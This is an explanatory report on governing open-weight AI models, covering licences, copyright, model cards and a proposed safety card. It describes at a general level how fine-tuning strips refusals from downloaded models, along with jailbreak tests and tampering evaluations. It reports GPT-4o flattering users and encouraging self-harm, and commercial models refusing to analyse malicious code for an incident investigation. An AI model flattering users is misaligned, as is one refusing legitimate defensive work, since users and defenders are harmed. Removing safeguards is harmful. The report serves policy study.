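# Governing open-weight AI models at release, in deployment and after harm

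## What changes once a model's weights are public

Anyone can download the weights, or trained parameters, of an open-weight AI model, then run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. The timeline of main releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and later includes releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and OpenAI. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on company servers, and customers can only send requests to them.

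Open models are no longer far behind closed ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) points out that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. He also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a closed model has an ability that worries a government today, a downloadable model will probably have it within a year, without the controls that the closed model's developer runs on its own servers.

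### What is in the download

A language model turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights, and calculates a probability for every word that might come next. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the predictions fit the training text better. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on tiered release, treats their public release as central to the debate about openness in AI.

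Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The model takes up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight and 810 gigabytes at two. Even the one-byte version needed eight specialised chips, which in early 2025 cost about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in total, before servers and electricity. But people can rent such machines, and a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

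The download usually leaves out the training data and the training code. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open source", which would imply that most developers release more than they do. Someone with only the weights cannot repeat the training, but they can do almost everything else, including train the model further, without going through the developer's servers.

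### One model, from training to use

While OpenAI was building gpt-oss-120b, for example, it had full oversight of the model. It chose the data, ran the tests and could have cancelled the release. It also retrained the model for harmful purposes to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

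OpenAI released an open-weight language model in August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. At release, a developer can set out terms and information in a licence, an acceptable use policy and a model card. The licence states what recipients may legally do with the weights. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly anything, while others, including Meta's for Llama, carry restrictions. The acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids, but it is binding only if a licence or contract makes it so. The model card describes the model's origin, abilities, limits and risks. However carefully a developer writes these documents, it may have no way to see whether anyone reads or follows them.

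The file then goes to a hosting platform, a site that stores and distributes weights. Hugging Face is the best known, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A platform can count downloads, ask users to register or apply for access, and take a model down, but it cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

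Some people who download the model change it. A modifier is anyone who makes a derivative, meaning a new model made from an existing one. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, edit its weights directly, or distil it by training a second model to imitate it. OpenAI does not know what a modifier did unless the modifier publishes the result and describes it honestly. Other people, often strangers in different countries, make further derivatives from these, and researchers still lack good tools for tracing which model came from which. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing how the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods, and those methods do not yet handle merged models.

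A deployer is anyone who runs a model in a product, a service or their own work, though some laws define the word more narrowly. A company that runs gpt-oss behind a customer-service chatbot sees what its customers type and what the model answers, and it can log or filter the exchanges, close an account or shut the service down. When a private person runs the model on their own hardware, no one else sees the prompts.

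### What a closed developer can still do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could do because the model ran on systems it controlled. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss, whose weights are public, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such a fix works only for those who choose to adopt it.

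Several of a developer's powers over a model depend on hosting it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists rolling back versions, monitoring use, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, spotting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards and investigating abuse. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy as soon as somebody downloads it. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

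Developers of closed models also lack full control over them. Users trick hosted models into harmful answers, and Solaiman and colleagues note that customers who may fine-tune a closed model through its maker's servers can override its safety training. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can undo the existence of copies, but it is still possible to limit how many people use them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from the main platforms is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about business users, who would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of those companies. A government can therefore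 considerably reduce a released model's audience but not eliminate it, and the remaining users may well include the ones it worries about most.

### Safeguards after release

Developers protect a model partly with filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and partly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone running their own copy can leave out the filters and alter the weights to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues write that removing the refusals may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models with comparatively strong defences, though they are unsure how much the need for suitable training data would slow an attacker.

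The largest models are harder to alter, because even running them takes costly hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but they note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. People share these altered models openly, under labels such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number on Hugging Face at about 7,000, though this figure doesn't show how many people use them or for what. The evidence of harm is much more direct for image models. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

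Safeguards also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's refusals. A company that trains an open model on its own support tickets may make it less safe, and will not find out unless it tests the model again, because the developer's safety results cover only the original version.

Whether developers can build safeguards that survive modification is still an open question. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, covering training data, training methods, testing, staged release and the tracing of models after release. The most promising work so far removes hazardous material before training, since a modifier cannot easily restore knowledge that the model never had. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, but it also discarded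 many harmless documents. Filtering has worked well for knowledge related to biological weapons, but an attempt on gpt-oss proved ineffective, and a filtered model can still use a textbook that a user supplies. Defences that developers add after training have done worse. Their designers often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but other teams have then broken them with far less effort than those reports suggest.

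Developers of open-weight models document few safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in no more than a few sentences. Only the documentation for gpt-oss covered tests against tampering. None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or methods for tracing copies. The researchers stress that developers may have taken measures they did not document, but a deployer who has only the documentation cannot know whether they did.

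### The case for openness

Open release has large benefits, and some of them come from the same properties that make it risky. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Hospitals and law firms can use a model without sending sensitive records off their premises. Speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt a model for themselves, and no supplier can later withdraw or change it. Open weights can also help defenders. According to Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in the summer of 2026, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications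 agency, recognised that open weights also spread the market beyond a few large developers.

People who accept all of this still disagree about the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping the top tier closed and the lower tiers open. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers would be unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. He is probably right about a ban by one country. But his argument is a much weaker reason for releasing a model without tests, terms or documents, because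 those still affect the many people who use it in good faith.

### Who can still act

Institutions can intervene at three points. At release, the developer can attach licence terms and publish a model card. While the model is in use, laws or contracts can require deployers to monitor it and report problems. After a modified copy has caused harm, developers, platforms, deployers and authorities can share what they know and limit the damage. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, similarly distinguishes model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers.

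Once a model's weights are public, the knowledge, power and duty to deal with a fault tend to fall to different people. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot, which runs on a stranger's modified version of a well-known model, gives dangerous medical advice. The company can switch off its own chatbot, but it may not know whether the fault came from the original developer, the stranger or its own settings, and it has no list of the other companies using the same version. The hosting platform could take the file down if somebody told it about the fault. The original developer might recognise the fault at once, but has never heard of the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should answer for harm when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. Any assessment of a licence, law or platform rule meant to govern these models should therefore ask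 who has the knowledge, power and duty to act.

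## Use restrictions in model licences: OpenRAIL, Llama and Gemma

A model's licence is the document most likely to place a legal duty on the people who download the model. From 2022, several developers used their licences to forbid particular uses, such as harassment or unlicensed medical advice. The best-known of these behavioural-use licences are the OpenRAIL family (Open and Responsible AI Licences), Meta's community licence for its Llama models, and Google's terms for its open-weight Gemma models. The restrictions are fairly clear on paper, but it is much less clear that a developer could enforce them against somebody who ignored them.

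### The clauses

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the Gemma models before Gemma 4, are a typical example. Google lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the models, but only in line with the agreement. A person accepts the agreement by using the model, without having to sign anything. Google also defines Gemma as the listed weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so the agreement is meant to bind people who got a copy from someone else as well as those who downloaded it from an official page.

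The Gemma agreement incorporates a separate policy that lists the forbidden uses, making it binding by reference. The policy covers harm and infringement, illegal activity, deception and sexually explicit material, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement, though it cannot exercise that right over a downloaded copy.

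Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the recipient. They must also tell the recipient about the restrictions, provide a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they changed. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions of Gemma and also separate models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution too, so a company that sells access to a Gemma chatbot has to bind its customers to the restrictions. Google may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete every copy and derivative they hold.

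Meta included its own list of forbidden uses in the Llama licence. For Llama 2, it prohibited promoting violence or terrorism, impersonating someone without consent, and practising medicine or law without a licence, among many other uses. It added to the list in later versions. With Llama 3.2, for example, it banned removing the model's safety measures, which on its face covers every "uncensored" derivative. Before Llama 3.1, Meta also forbade using Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model. It then replaced that rule with a requirement that the names of derivatives start with "Llama".

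The OpenRAIL licences carry similar lists of forbidden uses. The list in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, includes giving medical advice and interpreting medical results.

Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common permissive licences, do not list restricted uses. The table compares them with the Gemma terms, using information from Google and from Chae and colleagues.

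| | Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, change, share and sell | Yes, outside the forbidden uses | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden uses | Google's policy, and anything illegal | None | None |
| Duties when passing the model on | Bind recipients to the use restrictions, supply the terms, mark changes | Supply the licence, mark changes, keep notices | Keep notices |
| Patent licence | None stated | Yes, but it ends if the user sues over patents in the model | None stated |
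| Can the developer withdraw permission? | Yes, after a breach | No, apart from the patent licence | No |

The last row matters when a developer regrets a release. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft put on Hugging Face under an Apache licence and promptly deleted because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke their permission to use it.

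### What the newest models carry

Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0. One reason, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), is that the licence offers "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Meta still attached a use policy to Llama 4 in 2025. When it returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, it also chose Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), may have different terms, because a company can license each model differently.

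OpenRAIL licences have had a more mixed history. StarCoder 2, a model for writing code, still used one in 2024. By then Stability AI had written its own licence for its Stable Diffusion 3 Medium model that banned using the model to build other foundational models.

Competition probably explains part of the shift. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a media campaign in which Mark Zuckerberg called for American open models to be the best in the world. Many of their Chinese rivals have permissive licences. Such licences were already the norm. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences, while 17.8% had custom licences with a built-in use policy. The older restrictions still apply to the older models and to whatever people build from them.

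### Copyright in weights

A conventional software licence relies on copyright. Copying the program without permission would be infringement, so the copyright owner can attach conditions to the permission and sue anyone who breaks them. An American appeals court upheld this arrangement for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) examine each possible claim under American law and argue that this arrangement probably fails for model weights, because nobody owns a copyright in them.

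US copyright protects what humans create. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a picture or poem if the person only wrote a prompt, because the machine determined how the instruction was carried out. Training a model looks similar, since engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

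A decent argument for copyright in model weights is that compiled software is also a string of numbers that people cannot easily read, and copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no one wrote the weights. A developer might instead claim the model as a compilation of its training data. But developers rarely own that data, and they would have to tell a court that their models contain it, which is what the authors and publishers now suing them allege. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but this helps the developer little because users can run the same weights with other software.

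Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on the question when they reviewed it in 2026. Even a valid copyright would not support an infringement suit over every clause. Courts allow such suits only over limits tied to the rights copyright covers, such as copying and adaptation. They treat other promises as ordinary contract terms, and a promise not to give medical advice appears to be one of these.

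### Agreement, and people further down the chain

A contract claim needs an agreement. American courts require little to find one, and a site that displays its terms prominently can usually bind its users. Meta easily meets this standard because anyone who downloads Llama from its official repository has to click to accept the licence. But people constantly re-upload open models, sometimes with the licence altered or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a Hugging Face page, run by Stability AI, that let visitors use a Stable Diffusion model without linking to any terms. Someone who got a model this way would have a good case that they never agreed to any terms.

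Suppose a modifier fine-tunes Gemma and posts the result, and a stranger downloads it and uses it for fraud. A contract, unlike a copyright, can be enforced only against the people who made it. If the modifier left out Google's restrictions, the modifier broke an agreement with Google, but the stranger never made one. If the modifier included them, the stranger's promise was most obviously to the modifier, who may be an anonymous hobbyist with no wish to sue. Google could still argue that the stranger accepted its terms by using the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such arguments would succeed, because courts dislike restrictions that follow a thing from one holder to the next, especially when the person imposing them doesn't own it. Google's claim gets weaker each time the model is modified and passed on, and the terms are often lost along the way.

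Federal copyright law can also override a contract, a doctrine called pre-emption. Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for showing its transcriptions in search results, which Genius said broke its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Genius, which did not own the lyrics, could not use a contract to get what amounted to a copyright. In 2024 a judge in northern California rejected similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected and sold public posts. Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract. Google's terms for Gemma require disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, which is in the federal district where X's case was decided, although one trial judge's decision does not bind the others.

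Restrictions on harmful use are more likely to be upheld here than restrictions on competition. Henderson and Lemley expect many courts to reject a ban on training rival models, because it is close to a ban on copying. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, which is outside the scope of copyright law. A developer might well win a suit over a narrow, specific restriction if the court were favourable and the defendant had clicked to accept the restriction. Such a suit would be of little use against an anonymous user with a re-uploaded copy.

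### Breach without a lawsuit

It is also unclear what a developer would get if it won a lawsuit over a breach. Misuse usually harms someone other than the developer, which would struggle to put a figure on its own loss. Google's terms entitle it to have copies deleted, but it cannot check whether users have deleted them.

Stable Diffusion is the clearest case of users breaching a model licence without the developer enforcing it. Almost all licences for such image generators prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent. People have openly used modified versions to make these images on a large scale. Yet Henderson and Lemley, writing in late 2024, knew of no developer that had sued over this or any other responsible-use term. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but he relied on California's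 law against unfair business practices, so his case did not depend on a licence.

The nearest thing to enforcement came in March 2023, when Meta tried to stop unofficial copies of the first Llama model. It sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

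Other American statutes add little, even against people who strip out safeguards. The main federal anti-hacking law punishes unauthorised access to computers and data, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a site's rules is not enough to violate it. A person who edits weights on their own computer already has access to all of them. Copyright law forbids breaking digital locks, but the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails does not count as breaking one.

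Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers have not sued because they have more to lose than to gain. Cost alone cannot explain it, since some developers are among the largest companies in the world. Developers train their models on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against the terms of those sites. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly might strengthen the case against itself. If it lost, it would help set a precedent against its own licence. Henderson and Lemley also expect developers to enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harm, because their commercial interest lies in preventing competition.

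### Compliance without enforcement

Companies still have reasons to obey. Henderson and Lemley accept that a business may follow a licence to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who has shown that people feel they should keep to contracts that a court would not enforce. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, take the legal risk more seriously, arguing that one breach can spread to every later derivative and is then hard to repair because nobody knows all the models that depend on the first. They too acknowledge that weights may not be copyrightable and that someone who never accepted a licence may not be bound by it.

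A use restriction probably influences a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it may settle an internal argument about whether to launch a doubtful product. A fraudster has much less reason to care about it. Use restrictions can also deter good-faith researchers. Meta's ban on removing the safety measures of Llama 3.2 has no exception for such research, and researchers have complained that terms like this discourage them from testing released models.

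### Who decides what is forbidden

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models. It identified 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, contained only 14. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. The weapons count may be low, because Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, and a policy could forbid weapons-making under a broader heading. Even so, a company that builds a product on several models may have to follow several different lists of restrictions. Klyman points out that developers alone decide what to restrict and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

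Many people in the open-source movement reject use restrictions altogether. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not allow a licence to discriminate against a field of endeavour, so a licence that bars medical or military use does not qualify. In 2023 it declared that Meta's Llama 2 licence was not open source. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because the public has some say in legislation but none in a company's terms. They also worry that a blanket licence ban on medical diagnosis could do real harm if it became widespread.

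This argument is strong for harms that a legislature can ban, such as child sexual abuse material. It is weaker for hate speech and some kinds of disinformation, which the US Constitution largely prevents the government from banning. A private licence could forbid them, if it were enforceable. Lawmakers also still use licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that preserves hidden labels in AI-generated content.

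Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2024) want to keep use restrictions and make them more uniform. In a passage that Henderson and Lemley quote, they call for "standardized customization", in which developers would use software tools to adapt standard clauses to their needs. Sensitive fields such as healthcare could have their own clauses. Duan and colleagues have drafted something similar, a small set of model licences called ModelGo, in which a developer picks from options such as attribution, non-commercial use and responsible use. Standard clauses would make it easier to combine models and to know what is forbidden, but they would not satisfy the Open Source Initiative or address the doubts over copyright and consent.

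### Proposals to rewrite the licence

Some developers already publish a use policy beside a permissive licence. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, most of which come under Apache 2.0, but neither the licence nor the model cards refer to it. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy has little legal force. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything, and it lists all the conditions for redistribution, so a separate document can't take some of those rights away.

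One proposal would rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models. The draft replaces source-code terms with definitions of models, derivative models and outputs. Anyone who modified a model would have to record the changes in the model card, and anyone who used the model or its outputs to train another model for release would have to begin the new model's name with the original's. A new section attaches a use policy, borrowed from Meta's policy for Llama 4, which takes priority over the general grant of rights. The developer could terminate the licence immediately after a serious breach. Under another section, the licence gives no rights in the training data.

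The draft would remove the contradiction between licence and policy. It also widens the grant from copyright to "intellectual property or other rights", apparently in case copyright does not cover weights. But a developer cannot license a right it does not have, and a person who receives a copy without the licence would still not have agreed to its terms.

Gagnon and colleagues propose "modifiable" licences, under which a developer could later require everyone to move to a newer version, add a use restriction or withdraw permission entirely. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to adjust. In their example, a developer releases a model that analyses how workers move in order to prevent accidents, learns that others are using it for mass surveillance, and bans that use with 30 days' notice. Microsoft could have used such a power over WizardLM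 2. Gagnon and colleagues concede that changing the licence file alone would be unlikely to reach every later copy.

Chae and colleagues likewise accept that suing over model licences is difficult in practice. They would rely partly on hosting platforms, which could make users acknowledge the terms before a download and could delist models that people repeatedly misuse. A platform can do both under its own rules, even if no court would enforce the developer's licence.

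## What model cards disclose: an audit of 500 models

A model's licence sets out what people who download it may do with it. The model card is the usual place to look for how the developer made and tested the model, which people need to know to decide whether they should use it in those ways.

### From a two-page form to a README file

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each trained model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. The proposal responded to faults that were discovered only after companies had deployed their systems. For instance, commercial face-recognition software made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The researcher Joy Buolamwini began investigating such software when it failed to detect her face.

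The original card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its main purpose was to break results down by group. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles, the breakdown showed that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other people. A second sample card compared two versions of a program that flags toxic comments. The first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly and the later one did much better, so an old card can mislead people about a new version.

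On Hugging Face, the card is the README file that visitors see on a model's page. It has free text and a structured header. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the header can name the licence, the training datasets, the base model and any newer version. The site uses these entries for search filters and links. Many software libraries fill in part of the header automatically when somebody uploads a model. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes the card and every section in it as optional.

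### What the audit counted

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a card for 498 models (99.6%), an explicit licence for 425 (85.0%), safety-related fields for 376 (75.2%) and an acceptable use policy for only 106 (21.2%). The last figure leaves out Alibaba's separate policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Including that policy would have nearly doubled the share.

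The safety figure needs the most careful interpretation. The researchers searched the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Keywords for information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and those for harmful bias in 183.

These counts are probably too high, because many of the keywords are ordinary words. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the weapons category, and "capabilities" and "availability" count towards information security. A card that advertises a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count towards the two most common categories without mentioning any risk. An instruction to set up a "Python environment" would count as a mention of environmental impact.

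This kind of error can be large. In an earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched model documents for ethics-related words and then read a sample of the hits. Of the 243 Hugging Face cards they read, 88 (36.2%) had no ethical content. The word "private" often referred to an unreleased dataset, and "bias" was sometimes a statistical term. Many of the cards that did discuss ethics had identical passages, apparently copied from one project to another. Chae and colleagues used a different list and do not report a comparable check, so their error rate is unknown.

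Even a perfect keyword search could not distinguish a test result from a disclaimer, or a true statement from a false one. It would also give a low score to a developer who put safety results in a separate technical report. The 75.2% figure is best read as a generous estimate of the share of popular models whose cards mention safety at all.

Chae and colleagues also checked whether more popular models had deeper documentation, which they measured by counting keywords in each card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (an R² below 0.01). The developer was a better guide, since cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords and Qwen cards few. The sample included only very popular models, so the result does not show how they compare with obscure ones. The keyword count also partly reflects the length of a card. Still, a company choosing among well-known models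 has little reason to assume that a model with more downloads has better documentation.

### Untested warnings and undisclosed influence

Chae and colleagues criticize the cards' safety sections for relying on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. A company planning a customer-service chatbot needs to know what testers asked, how often the model gave a harmful answer, and whether it still refused when a user presented the request as fiction or worked up to it over several messages. Gao and colleagues similarly found that most cards outlined risks only briefly, and that the few suggestions for reducing them were rarely concrete enough to act on.

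The other complaint is that developers seldom disclose which other models influenced theirs. A developer can use an existing model to write training examples or score answers during training, or can train the new model to imitate it. The new model may then pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses and how it treats contested subjects, even though it contains none of the older model's weights. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" because people who use or build on the new model can't tell where a behaviour came from or which other models may share it.

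Such influence easily crosses company and national borders, as it did with Inkling, the first open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On Hugging Face, the base-model field in a card's header covers fine-tuned versions, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), compressed versions and merges, but it has no category for a model that only supplied training data. A developer can explain such a link in the card's free text, but model documentation may contain little detail. In *Inkling* (2026), Willison found the model's card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies and wrote that its separate document on training data had "almost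 nothing of interest in it".

### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues have drafted a "safety card" for open-weight models and designed it to be compatible with the EU's Model Documentation Form. The card has nine parts, numbered 0 to 8.

Under Part 0, the card describes one release and does not guarantee safe use. In Part 1, the developer identifies the model by name, version, type, size and training compute. The developer also lists any tools the model can use, such as a web browser, along with its intended and discouraged uses, and ticks the conditions to expect after release, such as fine-tuning by other people.

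Part 2 covers the model's heritage. The developer names the base model, down to the exact saved version, and describes any merging or further training. The developer also lists every other model that influenced this one, how it did so, and what it may have affected, such as reasoning, style or refusals. If possible, the developer estimates how much of the training data came from each source. This part also covers the filtering of synthetic data, the copyright status of the training data, and anything the developer does not know about the model's origins.

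Part 3 covers alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. For each stage of this training, the developer records whether the feedback came from people or from another AI model. If it came from a model, the developer names that model and reports how much of its feedback people checked. Other questions cover who attacked the model in tests and whether the developer acted on the findings.

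In Part 4, the developer replaces general warnings with observed behaviour, reporting how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). The developer also gives the number of test prompts, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. Checklists cover medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm, child safety, bias, and hidden instructions in text that the model reads. The last checklist, on open weights, covers whether testers confirmed that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, how much effort it took and which method worked best.

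Part 5, for benchmark scores, is optional. Part 6 lists known failures and gaps in testing. In Part 7, the developer warns anyone modifying the model that the results do not carry over to derivatives, and asks them to retest and update the card. Part 8 lists where to find the licence, the acceptable use policy and the technical report, notes any conflicts between them, and gives a contact for safety concerns.

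The template would address both complaints if developers filled it in properly, but a developer can tick a box such as "resists role-play jailbreaks" without having run a test, which makes the claim hardly better than a vague warning. The question about the most effective way to remove the safeguards is also risky, because a detailed public answer would help attackers. Developers could report how much effort removal takes and leave out the method.

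Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model called Harbor-8B to draft replies to patients' messages, and releases the result as Harbor-Clinic. A short version of its safety card might contain the entries below. Both models and all the numbers are fictional.

| Part | Entry for Harbor-Clinic |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope | Version 1.0 only; no guarantee of safe use |
| 1. Identity | Chat model, 8 billion weights, no tools. For drafts that a nurse reviews; not for diagnosis, doses or unsupervised replies |
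| 2. Heritage | Base model: Harbor-8B, March version. A closed commercial model wrote 9,000 of the 12,000 training dialogues and may have influenced tone and refusals |
| 3. Alignment | Fine-tuning on example dialogues only. Nurses checked 600 of them. No outside testers |
| 4. Observed behaviour | 200 direct harmful requests: refused 81%, against 96% for Harbor-8B. 200 role-play requests: refused 58%, against 85%. A model judged the answers and a person checked 50. No test of gradual escalation or deliberate safeguard removal |
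| 5. Benchmarks | None |
| 6. Known gaps | English only; no tests on messages about children or pregnancy |
| 7. Derivatives | Retest after any further training |
| 8. Related documents | Apache 2.0 licence; no acceptable use policy; contact address for faults |

A clinic with this card would know that fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, which it could not have learned from the card for Harbor-8B. It could then add a filter or choose another model. If somebody later found that the closed commercial model gave dangerous advice about a drug, the clinic would know to check Harbor-Clinic for the same fault. The gaps in the card are also useful, because a children's hospital could see that nobody had tested the model for use with children.

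### Reporting the worst case

Harbor-Clinic's developer did not test what the model could do after an attacker modified it, and few real developers apart from OpenAI report such a test. Besides ten language models, Casper and colleagues examined six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and found no tampering tests in the generators' technical reports. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary safety tests, which measure the model as released, can establish only a lower bound on the harm a modified copy could do, while tests that deliberately tamper with the model give a better idea of the upper bound.

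The best-known example is OpenAI's harmful retraining of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined what a capable attacker could achieve in biology and cybersecurity. It compared the retrained versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

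A model card could report all of this in a few sentences. Developers can disclose such a result without showing attackers how to reproduce it, as OpenAI did by publishing only an outline of its procedure and keeping the altered weights private. A card should also explain the limits of the comparison. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models for harm, so it underestimated their worst case and, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. They therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as how it compares with existing models.

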